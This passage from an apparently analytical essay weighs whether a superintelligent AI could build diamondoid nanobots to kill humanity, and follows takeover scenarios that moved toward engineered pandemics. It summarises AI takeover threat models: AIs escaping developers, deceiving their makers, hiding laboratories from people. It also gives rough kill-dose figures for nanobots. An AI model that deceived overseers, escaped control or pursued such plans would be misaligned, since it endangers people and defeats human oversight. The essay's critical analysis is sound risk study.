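A molecule that changes shape must have some weak internal bonds, so it shakes violently at room temperature, and attaching it to a rigid arm does not steady it. The blogger went further than Smalley had in 2003, arguing that a machine with enzymes needs a ribosome to make them, amino acids to make them from, and water to keep them folded. Such a machine would be a living cell with mechanical arms added, and the arms would be useful only for building more arms.

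The most popular reply was that mechanosynthesis makes selective catalysts unnecessary, because the machine puts each molecule exactly where it should go. The blogger later answered that this solves only part of the problem, because atoms moving from one stable arrangement to another must pass through one with higher energy. Holding the molecules in position makes them more likely to meet in the right way, but it doesn't lower that energy. The machine often still needs a catalyst, whose atoms surround the reacting ones and make the higher-energy arrangement easier to reach.

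The reader who had made the first point then asked about the tools that Freitas and Merkle had simulated, which look nothing like enzymes. The germanium tool is a stiff cage that gets its selectivity from the difference between two kinds of bond. The experiments in Osaka and Nottingham had shown that a tip can rearrange strongly bonded silicon by force, without an enzyme. An organic chemist who checked a later essay by titotal added that some small catalysts are held together entirely by covalent bonds and work without changing shape much. Stiffness can make a catalyst more active if it doesn't stop the molecules from binding, but chemists often get better results by leaving some room for movement.

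The blogger was therefore wrong to treat flexibility as a requirement for all selective chemistry. The remaining objection is that none of the nine tools Freitas and Merkle proposed in 2007 splits carbon dioxide or captures light. Anyone designing a diamond replicator that gets its carbon from air and its energy from light would have to invent rigid tools for those jobs, or else put enzymes in a wet compartment sealed off from the dry one.

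The blogger also asked how a nanobot with a diamond shell could divide if nothing removes carbon from finished diamond at low temperature. This is the weakest of the objections. In the 2004 simulations, the dimer tools were better at removing a newly placed pair of carbon atoms from the surface than at leaving it there. A machine could also copy itself without cutting itself in two, either by building the copy outside itself or by making its shell from separate plates. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, live in rigid silica boxes and divide without dissolving them. The two halves of the box separate, and each daughter cell keeps one half and grows another to fit inside it.

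### What the commenters conceded

Many of the blogger's objections are that solving one problem in a particular way creates another. One commenter replied that a designer can change several things at once. The blogger had assumed, for example, that energy would arrive as molecules, which need an airlock. Electricity or a moving rod can carry energy into a vacuum through a solid wall or a tight seal, so a machine that used them would need fewer openings, though it would still need one for carbon.

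Another reader complained that the case depended on too many steps. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. The same arithmetic applies to the machine. In a discussion of diamondoid factories, titotal pointed out that a single unworkable step would make the whole process fail. Each side could therefore ask the other for a complete proof, though nobody in the comments offered a complete design. Simson Garfinkel noticed a similar problem in 1990, which was that a new design could always replace a refuted one.

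A reader who had studied the mechanical computer in *Nanosystems* also criticized the control system, arguing that the computer would waste at least a hundred times more energy than Drexler had calculated. More friction also means more random motion, which makes the position of each rod less certain. The reader agreed that a larger and slower version would work eventually, but doubted that it could compete with transistors.

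The best reply conceded that dry machines might never multiply as fast as *E. coli*, which can double its numbers in 20 minutes when food is plentiful. They wouldn't need to if an AI used modified living cells to multiply and gather material, and kept the dry machines for products that cells can't make, such as very good computers. Chip factories show that slow, expensive machines can still be worth building. This is a sound defence of molecular manufacturing, but the diamond machines in the takeover scenario multiply themselves, and giving that job to living cells makes the plan mainly biological.

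### A physicist's verdict

titotal mostly followed what had happened when people tried to build the machines, whereas the blogger had listed obstacles. After describing the simulated tools and Moriarty's ten months of work on diamond, titotal concluded that a technology is not inevitable just because nobody has proved it impossible. Placing one pair of carbon atoms had been too hard, and a nanofactory would have to place many pairs in succession without its tools sticking to the work. To survive by itself, it would also need to harvest carbon, power its tools and move around.

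titotal wrote that molecular nanotechnology looked "about 20 years away from being '20 years away'", and guessed that at the current rate of research it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all. The figure is a physicist's judgement and does not come from a model. Cowie and colleagues have since placed carbon dimers by mechanical force, though on silicon, so the first item on titotal's list no longer looks out of reach. The rest of the list is unchanged.

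When titotal asked about the scenario, Moriarty replied, "We are a long, long, loooong way from the scenario Yudkowsky describes." He said that in the 33 years since IBM's researchers moved xenon atoms, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Experimenters mostly pushed, pulled or slid atoms across a surface, and routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much more complicated.

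The essay also raised two questions about the protein route that Yudkowsky's scenario does not answer. titotal could see how biological machines might lead to better tools, but not how they would stop two reactive tools from fusing, or why a wobbling molecule in water would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

In the discussion that followed, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether titotal's doubts were about diamond or about nanotechnology in general. They were mostly about diamond. titotal gave a chance of between 0 and 10% that a self-copying diamondoid factory was possible even in principle, but more than 95% that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible in some material. Kokotajlo put the chance that the diamondoid factory was possible at about 80%. But when he guessed what a large number of superintelligent AIs would build,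 he gave 50% to some kind of very powerful nanofactory and only about 5% to one made of diamondoid. He thought they would probably find something easier that was good enough.

Another commenter under titotal's essay explained that giving up diamond means giving up the stiffness that was supposed to make the machines precise. In a softer material, molecules drift into place, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs other machines to repair it and clear away the failures. Cells work this way, so the further a design moves from diamond, the less reason there is to expect something far better than life.

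In a November 2023 comment on titotal's essay, Yudkowsky described recently switching to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria. Yudkowsky said the word "diamondoid" caused people to "panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for diamond's lattice of carbon atoms. With the new phrase, the scenario no longer depends on diamond, but any replacement material would also need a pathway. The new phrase also led to another argument, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

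### Proteins and static cling

For about fifteen years, Yudkowsky had been saying that living things are weak because their proteins are "held together by static cling". Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together, but in his account proteins depend on van der Waals forces, the weak attractions that arise as electrons shift about in neighbouring atoms. He made versions of this claim in essays, on Twitter and after a TED talk, usually to explain why an AI could build something much tougher than a bacterium.

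A few weeks after Yudkowsky's comment, titotal called the claim false in a second essay and gave typical energies for the main kinds of bond. For comparison, the thermal energy at room temperature is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol).

| Kind of bond | Typical energy (kJ/mol) | Multiple of thermal energy |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent, between two carbon atoms | about 350 | 140 |
| Ionic, between opposite charges | 170 to 1,500 | 70 to 600 |
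| Hydrogen bond | about 10 | 4 |
| Van der Waals | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 |

Every link in a protein's chain of amino acids is covalent. As the chain folds, hydrogen bonds between parts of its backbone form coils and sheets. Several forces help pack these together, sometimes including covalent bonds between sulphur atoms. titotal counted the bonds in a picture of one folded sheet and found that about 90% were covalent and the rest were hydrogen bonds. titotal argued that nobody who knew this would talk about a "covalently bonded" alternative to biology.

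The organic chemist who checked the essay agreed with most of it but thought that counting bonds proved little. In water, proteins hold their shape mainly through hydrogen bonds and the tendency of their oily parts to avoid water. The second effect comes from the surrounding water and isn't strictly a bond. Yudkowsky was right that many proteins rely on weak interactions to stay folded, but he named the wrong ones.

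The chemist also explained why weak bonds don't always make a weak material. Collagen and keratin, the proteins that give skin and horn their strength, have covalent chains running along their whole length, with many weaker bonds between neighbouring chains. About 35 hydrogen bonds have the same total energy as one carbon–carbon bond, so a long enough strand snaps when pulled before it slides free of the others.

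Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He argued that flesh is easier to cut than diamond because the forces between its molecules are about a hundred times weaker than diamond's bonds. He meant the comparison for people who imagine that living things must be soft. He withdrew an earlier statement that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin, the stiffening material in wood, is a counterexample. He also acknowledged that bone contains ionic bonds as strong as the bonds in diamond, and that it breaks more easily because its structure is irregular and full of faults.

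Yudkowsky argues that evolution favours weakly held shapes because they are easy to change. A small mutation in a protein often gives another protein that folds, while a rigid structure might need several changes at once before it worked. His example was the freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing. Evolution is known to have produced it only three times, twice in molecular machines. This is a reasonable argument that life has not tried every good design, but it does not show whether the untried designs include a diamond machine that can copy itself.

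A computational protein engineer partly defended Yudkowsky, calling the picture of proteins as spaghetti held together by static cling "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but a pretty good analogy for something people often overlook about them. The engineer understood Yudkowsky to mean an imaginary molecule that did a protein's work but held its shape with covalent bonds alone. Such a molecule should work over a much wider range of temperatures and in many liquids besides water. If forced to name one thing that holds proteins together, the engineer would have chosen the tendency of their oily parts to avoid water.

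The defensible part of Yudkowsky's argument is that heat or the wrong solvent can unfold a protein without breaking its chain, while a machine with covalent bonds throughout would survive both. But that resistance doesn't make the machine better in every way. titotal pointed out that wood resists cracking better than diamond, which shatters under a hammer. Many proteins also refold after mild heating, because the chain is intact.

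Weak bonds are also useful because they are easy to break. An enzyme can release its product because it binds it weakly, whereas the germanium tool had to be pulled off its dimer and often failed. The organic chemist also mentioned repair. A cell can split a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, but a machine with a broken diamond part would have to take it apart almost atom by atom. Yudkowsky was right that weak interactions keep many proteins folded, though wrong about which ones matter most, and titotal was right that a replicator might work better with them.

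The argument was partly about how easily the machines could kill. Yudkowsky wrote that they would rip open human cells, whose membranes are held together only by weak forces between molecules. That description of membranes is fair, but one commenter noted that parasites already get through flesh without being made of diamond.

### Life outside the factory

Drexler's own supporters thought that a free-living replicator would be much harder to build than a factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of five things such a replicator would need in one tiny package. It would have to move around, keep out chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and computer, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build new machines from them. The fabricators in a nanofactory would do only the last of these, and would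 stop working if someone unplugged them.

By 2003 Drexler's plans did not include free-roaming replicators. In a later comment on an article in the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology*, he called grey-goo scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. That description plays down the book's own warning about artificial bacteria.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the most careful attempt to work out what such a replicator could do outdoors. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on a draft. He assumed that someone could build the machines and asked how fast they could spread.

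If a replicator weighed as much as the smallest living cells and copied itself every 100 seconds, its descendants could in theory consume all the usable carbon in living things in about two hours. Heat would stop them long before that. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, and estimated the mass of all life at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10^23 joules. A planet 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10^16 watts more into space, so it would need about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months, to shed that heat. Machines that worked faster would make the planet hotter and be detectable sooner.

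The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the machines could finish in two months with the same warming, and at 0.1, which Drexler thought possible in theory, they could finish in 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient, and noted that after billions of years of evolution life still uses about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. In a mailing-list message, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) questioned the assumption that the heat would hold the machines back by forcing them to work at higher temperatures.

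Most of this limit doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's replicators, because they run on sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth without them. Freitas considered that case separately, in his analysis of what he called "gray dust", airborne machines that build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this calculation for replicators blacking out the sky in under three days.

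The supply of carbon and sunlight limits how fast the machines can copy themselves. A machine one micrometre in radius, with a tenth of its surface devoted to catching gas, would take about three and a half hours to collect enough carbon for a copy and between 3 and 15 hours to collect enough energy, depending on the light. Smaller machines would copy themselves faster because they have more surface for their mass, but ultraviolet light would destroy them without a shield. Freitas settled on a machine 275 nanometres in radius, with a graphite shield that takes up about 99% of its volume. It would copy itself in about 46 minutes, and the machines would block out the sun after two days.

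The two-day figure assumes constant bright sunlight. At the lower end of Freitas's range for sunlight, the same formulas give about eleven days, which is still alarmingly fast. The assumptions about chemistry are more doubtful. Freitas called a replicator made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen "very difficult". Of three existing designs for diamondoid parts, one was 91% those elements by weight, but the other two were more than half silicon, which air contains only as dust. His formulas also leave out the time and energy needed to keep oxygen and water away from the tools, and the LessWrong blogger's strongest objection applies to this omission.

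A machine built to kill people also doesn't have to consume the biosphere or darken the sky. Freitas calculated that killing a person within one second, the timing in Yudkowsky's scenario, would take about five trillion machines drilling through the person's tissues, weighing 42 grams in total. For eight billion people, that comes to some 340,000 tonnes. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making them would release less heat than all human energy use did in 47 minutes of 1998, based on Freitas's figure in *Nanomedicine*. Spread through the air, they would block about 0.02% of sunlight, far less than the 1% change he thought existing instruments could detect.

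Diamond-based replicators would be much harder to hide in the blood. Five trillion machines is about one for every five red blood cells, so they would be visible under an ordinary microscope. A smaller dose would take far longer to work. By Freitas's formula, halving the dose quadruples the time to kill, and one milligram of machines would need about 60 years. Poison would be quicker at such low doses, but bacteria already make some of the deadliest poisons known, so using poison would not require diamond.

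Freitas was confident that people could stop an outbreak if they watched for one. He proposed countering gray dust by launching 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots from each of a million sites, to sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. This would require people to have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's, but in Yudkowsky's scenario only the AI has it.

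## Whether a superintelligence could get past the objections

The objections so far concern what human chemists and physicists have achieved or might achieve. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the engineer is a superintelligent AI, which might soon solve problems that defeated one university team. Several readers of titotal's essay replied that it had therefore addressed the wrong question. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in the most detail, in comments under the essay in September and October 2023.

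### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo agreed with titotal that ordinary human science would probably not produce Drexler's machines within a lifetime. He asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He chose that limit because, if the work took ten years or more, they would probably have found a better way to take over.

He first put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at 80%, or 95% if it could be made of any material. He thought that if the machine is possible, a galactic empire of superintelligences working on it for a million years would certainly build it, and titotal agreed. Humanity's efforts so far have not been enough and the empire's would be, so the amount of work required lies somewhere in the enormous range between them.

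Kokotajlo next asked whether clever ideas, experiments, or computing power for simulations would run short first. He expected a million superintelligences to come up with ideas easily, but could not decide between the other two. Since nobody knows how many experiments or how much computing power the job needs, he argued for spreading one's guesses over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could do many powers of ten more research than people have done, which might well be enough. He used this reasoning to give a 50% chance to some very powerful nanofactory and 5% to a diamondoid one, though he called these numbers wild guesses.

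The argument depends heavily on which resource is scarce. Suppose the amount of work required is equally likely to fall anywhere within the twelve powers of ten above what people have done so far. If the AIs can do a million times as much of the scarce activity as people have, they cover six of the twelve, and their chance of success is 50%. If they can do a million times as much thinking but only a hundred times as many experiments, and the job depends on experiments, they cover two of the twelve, and their chance falls to 17%.

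Diamond is an unlikely material by both men's estimates. If Kokotajlo accepted titotal's upper limit of 10% for the probability that a diamondoid version is possible, and changed nothing else, his 5% estimate would drop to about 0.6%, but his 50% estimate would barely change. The chemists' case against diamond could therefore be entirely right without weakening his argument much.

Titotal's figure for other materials was also above 95%, but it covered a broader range of outcomes than Kokotajlo's 95%. Titotal meant anything self-replicating that outdid bacteria, and had no idea by how much it could, while Kokotajlo meant a programmable machine dramatically better than ordinary life. An improved microbe might fit titotal's description but fall well short of Kokotajlo's.

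Kokotajlo also thought that the failure of Yudkowsky's particular design was very little evidence against the broader idea. Someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane, but birds had already shown that such flight was possible, whereas nothing in nature shows that a dry replicator made of diamond is possible.

### Human hands or robots

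titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, because they would presumably have different goals and some would gain by betraying the plan to humans. Even if they did cooperate, titotal guessed that they would fail to build the machines within a few years, because experiments would hold them up. An AI working in secret could employ people in a laboratory, but then the work would go at a human pace. Or it could use an automated laboratory, but people would have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years.

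Kokotajlo answered that people would only carry out the AIs' instructions, without having to understand the results or decide what to try next, so the research could move much faster than human science. He thought a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most. But he was assuming that the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants" and did not need to hide. He accepted that they would get less done if they had to hide.

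titotal replied that somebody in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world, and that AIs able to prevent this by controlling minds would hardly need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo asked whether titotal would expect failure even if such a nation existed. The exchange ended there, so they never settled whether their disagreement was about laboratories or about how AIs would come to control a country.

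Kokotajlo's AIs already command an obedient nation and its laboratories, which makes fast research more believable but changes the role of nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI with an email account and one unwitting helper uses nanotechnology to become able to kill everyone. Kokotajlo's AIs might still want it as a weapon against other countries, but they would have gained most of their power by other means.

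### The cost of exact chemistry

An AI could avoid the dilemma if it could calculate the chemistry and send the laboratory a finished design. Schrödinger's equation, published in 1926, describes how electrons behave in molecules, and in principle it predicts which bond will break when a tool pulls away from a surface. But solving it exactly takes an impossible amount of computing for all but the smallest systems.

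The calculation is hard because every electron affects every other, so it has to consider all their positions together. Suppose a computer divides each direction of space into ten points, which is very coarse. One electron then has 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible positions. Two electrons have a million combinations of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, which gives 10^84 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Symmetry removes many of these, but the number still multiplies with each added electron.

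Chemists therefore use approximations. One of the most trusted methods, a form of coupled-cluster theory, often predicts reaction energies to within 1 kilocalorie per mole (0.043 eV), a standard known as chemical accuracy. In its usual form, its computing time rises with the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the system multiplies the time by 2^7, or 128. The computing time of density functional theory (DFT), which was used to simulate the diamond tools, rises with roughly the third power.

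| | Third power (DFT) | Seventh power (coupled cluster) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doubling the system | 8 times | 128 times |
| Cost of a system ten times larger | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
| Largest system on a computer a million times faster | 100 times larger | about 7 times larger |

More computing power alone would not help an AI much, because the time a coupled-cluster calculation takes rises steeply with the number of atoms. If a calculation on ten atoms takes an hour, one on 200 atoms, roughly the size of the 2004 model of the germanium tool, takes about 146,000 years. A million times more computing power would cut this to under two months, but a model of 2,000 atoms would then take over a million years.

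A superintelligence could get further with better methods, because the seventh-power scaling is specific to one method. Chemists have already greatly reduced the computation that coupled-cluster calculations need for large molecules by treating distant electrons more crudely, usually with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has a fast method that is accurate for every possible system, but an engineer would only need one that worked for the materials in the design.

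In an online discussion of titotal's work, a commenter compared the problem to protein folding, which also looked hopeless until AlphaFold. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company replied that AlphaFold learned from a huge archive of measured protein structures. No such archive exists for reactions in which a tool places carbon on diamond. AlphaFold's success is a good reason not to call the calculation impossible, but it depended on a lot of laboratory work.

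### When the approximation has to be right

DFT takes less computation because it replaces the combined positions of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. DFT would be exact if researchers knew the formula for one small part of the energy, called the exchange–correlation functional. They don't, so they choose among hundreds of approximate formulas, often by checking which one has matched experiments on similar systems.

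Small errors in calculated energies matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in a barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.3 eV changes it by a factor of about 100,000. A machine built in a billion steps needs a margin of 0.54 eV to average one mistake. If the calculated margin is 0.54 eV but the true margin is 0.34 eV, the machine will average more than 2,000 mistakes.

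An experiment on silicon tested a reaction whose energy margin was too small to calculate reliably. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculated energy of 5.213 eV for the bond between a tool and its pair of carbon atoms, and 5.184 eV for the bond the carbon would form with the surface. The difference of 0.029 eV slightly favours the tool keeping its carbon, but it is smaller than chemical accuracy, and the team considered the numbers too close for a confident prediction. In the laboratory, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts.

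The same team also made a version of the tool in which a carbon atom replaced the germanium atom holding the pair. The calculated margin grew to 0.30 eV, and the team expected the new tool to hold on to its carbon, which it did in all 163 attempts. An AI could therefore avoid many of the hard calculations by choosing only reactions with wide margins. That would leave it with fewer usable reactions, which was Smalley's complaint in 2003.

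### Machine learning since 2023

In 2023 titotal rejected the idea that better theory would make experiments unnecessary. Machine learning might speed up some calculations and make some larger ones possible, but AI had mainly helped titotal's own research with writing code and grant applications. titotal thought repeating Freitas and Merkle's project would give slightly more accurate results, cover more materials and perhaps produce a few more papers.

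That forecast now looks too modest about the calculations. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Skala, a functional that a neural network learned from data rather than one physicists wrote by hand. The Microsoft-led team trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most from very accurate calculations on small molecules. On a standard set of 76 reaction barriers, Skala's average error is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, or 0.08 eV. The average error is 7.84 kilocalories per mole, or 0.34 eV, for a traditional functional of the type that needs the least computation in the comparison. At room temperature, an error of 0.34 eV changes the calculated reaction rate by a factor of about 500,000, compared with about 20 for an error of 0.08 eV.

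Three older functionals did slightly better than Skala on these barriers, but functionals of their type require roughly three to six times as much computation. Across the full benchmark of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala was more accurate than all three.

Skala also weakens the argument that an AI would need new measurements to improve its chemistry. Its training energies came from calculations that take too much computing power to run on large systems, but Skala keeps much of their accuracy on larger molecules. Luise and colleagues suggest using such functionals to train faster models for still larger systems. An AI with plenty of computing power could do much of this without lab experiments.

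But Skala is least reliable for some of the electron arrangements that matter when bonds break. In a test on 200 small molecules, its average error was 1.23 kilocalories per mole overall and 0.92 for the 183 molecules whose electrons are well described by a single simple arrangement. The other 17 must therefore have averaged about 4.6, or 0.2 eV. Stretching a bond until it breaks often produces electron arrangements that are hard to describe in this way, and a tool placing carbon has to break a bond every time. Luise and colleagues acknowledge that they lack training data for such cases and that accurate data are hard to produce in quantity. The benchmarks also consist mostly of separate molecules, not diamond surfaces.

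Other researchers have used machine learning to make simulations larger and longer. In *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces*, Pedretti and Righi (2026) trained a model to predict the forces between carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon atoms, using 30,423 atomic arrangements calculated with DFT. Direct DFT simulations can follow a few hundred atoms for tens of picoseconds. Pedretti and Righi followed about 7,000 atoms for more than 8 nanoseconds as diamond slid over silicon nitride, and their software can handle a million atoms on 80 graphics processors.

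Simulations of this length would have helped with the germanium tool. If the simulated pull took 7 nanoseconds instead of one picosecond, it would slow from about 200 metres a second to about 3 centimetres a second. That is still much faster than a real microscope moves its tip, but the atoms would have 7,000 times longer to settle, and a researcher could repeat the pull hundreds of times instead of five.

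The force model is still limited by the accuracy of the DFT behind it. Pedretti and Righi compared the model with DFT on reactions that split hydrogen, oxygen and water on diamond. The barriers usually agreed closely, but some differed by up to a few tenths of an electronvolt, and any error in the DFT itself comes on top of that. They used a conventional functional, not one like Skala. The model is accurate enough to explore how a diamond part might slide, wear or fall apart, and to reject many bad designs, but not to certify a billion reaction steps.

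### Missing facts

Another participant in the online discussion proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and no useful new experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing the technology. The company founder gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where more time to think does not help.

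The comparison fits theory poorly. No equation determines the number of fingers, but the outcome of a reaction does follow from known physics, and Skala shows that people are still finding ways to calculate it with less computation. The comparison fits laboratory problems much better. Nobody can work out from the laws of physics whether a particular sample is dirty, which atom is at the end of a particular tip, or whether a motor has jammed, so somebody has to check.

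titotal made the same point about laboratory work. An AI learning the board game Go can play 100,000 games a minute, but an experiment has to wait while people order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. Much of the work consists of finding out why the last attempt failed, and titotal remarked that no AI could yet discover that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples.

### AI at the microscope

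By 2026 AI systems were doing some of this work. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, connected general-purpose language models to a scanning tunnelling microscope at Boston College and asked them to prepare its tip. Moriarty's team had a lot of trouble with this task, which can take an expert hours of repeated attempts.

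A human expert taught the AI how to restore the microscope's tip, and the software saved the lessons as notes. The team then deliberately spoiled the tip and left the AI to fix it without help. GPT-5.6 Sol restored it in 71 minutes, well enough to see individual atoms in a crystal of iron and tellurium. Claude Opus 5 restored a different tip in 116 minutes, although one of the microscope's motors had jammed. The team had told it about the jam, so it moved the tip in smaller steps. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same instructions, which suggests that more capable models will do better still.

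Even the successful runs depended on trial and error. Claude Opus 5 applied two identical pulses, each of 5 volts for a thousandth of a second. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. The result depended on the arrangement of atoms at the tip, which neither the AI nor the team could see, so the AI had to take another image after each pulse to see its effect.

The AI did worse when something unexpected went wrong. The first time the motor jammed, nobody told the AI. It noticed something odd, but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue, and ordered longer movements. In another run, the team secretly fitted a bent tip. The AI recognised that its methods were not working and stopped, but never worked out why. The human expert who took over could not get a good image with the bent tip either, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of intelligence.

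In a third run, the AI could not find a clean patch of crystal and recommended replacing the tip. A person turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, which exposed a fresh area, and the AI finished the job 29 minutes later. The microscope had no motor for turning the holder, so the AI could not have done this alone, however well it reasoned. Cheng and colleagues concluded that instruments may need extra sensors and motors before AI can run them independently. But some of the limits were deliberate. The software could have raised the voltage on the jammed motor, but the team had disabled that control for safety.

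Preparing a tip is only the first step in arranging atoms. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), Moriarty and his collaborators reviewed two decades of their own experiments and other groups' work on automation. Computers have been arranging atoms on surfaces without human help for more than ten years, and one group built an atomic memory in many thousands of automated steps. More recently, AI systems have learned by practice how to pull single molecules out of a layer and how to move silver atoms precisely.

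Most of this work involves sliding atoms across a surface. Building upwards means transferring atoms from the tip, which can change the tip each time. Moriarty's group has made a compact cluster of three copper atoms this way. Lowering the tip directly above an atom already on the surface only pushed that atom aside, so they approached from slightly to one side. They rarely managed to place several single atoms in a row, because the tip often dropped a clump instead. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI could learn to choose the right tip for each operation and correct errors, and how close this might bring researchers to Drexler's nanofactory. They are looking ahead a decade or more, and expect the irregular shapes of real tips to be an especially hard problem.

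An AI like the one in Boston might have saved Moriarty's team some of the ten months they spent on diamond, since it could have worked through the night and judged images as they appeared. But someone would still have needed to prepare the diamond and swap it for metal whenever the tip needed repair. Robots could do both jobs, but engineers would first have to build them into the vacuum chamber.

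### How much testing is left

A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people do, because it would choose them better and learn more from each. But even a perfect experimenter needs many trials to measure a small failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts, it would have to succeed about three million times in a row. At one attempt a minute, that takes 5.7 years on one microscope, or about two days on a thousand. Theory could replace some of these trials, but only after enough experiments had shown that it was accurate for that kind of reaction.

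Kokotajlo's obedient nation could afford a thousand specialised microscopes. An AI with only an email account would find them very hard to hide, and titotal thought people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping such a project if they looked. Better simulations help the hidden AI more than anything else described here, because computing is easier to conceal than a laboratory, but they do not let it turn a design into a working diamond machine with a handful of mail-order deliveries.

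Ben Snodin, who collects research on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, drew a different lesson from titotal's essay. He expected that if AI greatly accelerated all technology, molecular nanotechnology would arrive later than most other inventions because it is so hard, though perhaps still soon in calendar time. An AI trying to act quickly would then have many other inventions to choose from before nanobots were ready.

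## How takeover writers moved from nanobots to pathogens

In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, diamondoid bacteria kill everyone. In the two best-known takeover scenarios of 2025, engineered diseases cause most of the deaths, and molecular machines appear late or play a minor role. titotal published the critique of diamondoid bacteria in between, but the evidence that scientific objections changed the writers' minds is weaker than this timing suggests. An essay that gave bioweapons as an example appeared in the same month as Yudkowsky's scenario, and the writers who later chose pathogens mostly gave other reasons or none.

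### The scenarios

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in June 2022, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could beat humanity without being much cleverer than people. He summarised the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents weapons that can overpower any army, but did not rely on it. He mentioned nanotechnology only in a footnote that refers readers to another blog.

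Karnofsky's argument depends instead on the number of AIs. He imagines a company that uses 10^30 arithmetical operations to train one AI with the abilities of a person working remotely. If running the AI takes 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of computing would run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The company could therefore run about 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human helpers and acquire property where nobody could switch them off. From there they might build robots, break into other computers or develop powerful weapons. Karnofsky mentions bioweapons as an example but doesn't describe an attack.

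AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an AI takeover that uses biological weapons. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose first important model already has enough knowledge to give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons. In the darker of the story's two endings, later AIs deceive their makers and build up a large robot economy with human approval. In 2030 the AIs release biological weapons that spread quietly before killing nearly everyone, and drones kill the survivors.

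Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. Its middle part tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer and gathers money and helpers. Sable builds a specialised version of itself for biomedical work, and a pandemic follows in several waves. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and labour to replace the dead. Molecular machines appear only in the last chapter of the story, when Sable pushes its technology towards the limits of physics.

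The video channel AI in Context later retold the story and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The channel made Sable more like existing language models to show that a takeover might not require a major breakthrough in AI design. It kept the pandemic but simplified it.

Biology remained the familiar example in 2026, including for writers who were thinking about human attackers. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith was more worried than he had been in early 2023, when he argued that a language model could destroy humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how, for instance by educating bioterrorists.

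| Scenario | Date | Main weapon | Role of nanotechnology | Reason given for the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" | June 2022 | Diamondoid bacteria | It is the weapon | Human engineers had already analysed it, so a superintelligence could do at least as well |
| Karnofsky | June 2022 | Several, including bioweapons | A footnote | The argument should work without superintelligence |
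| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Bioweapons, then drones | An emerging technology by 2030 | The authors aimed for predictive accuracy |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | A pandemic | A later stage | A superintelligence would not need an overwhelming technological advantage |

Four works are too few to establish a trend across the literature. Takeover writers were using both nanobots and bioweapons in June 2022, so bioweapons did not simply replace nanobots after 2023. The change is clearer in Yudkowsky's own work, because he wrote the first scenario in the table and co-wrote the last.

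### What the authors said about their choices

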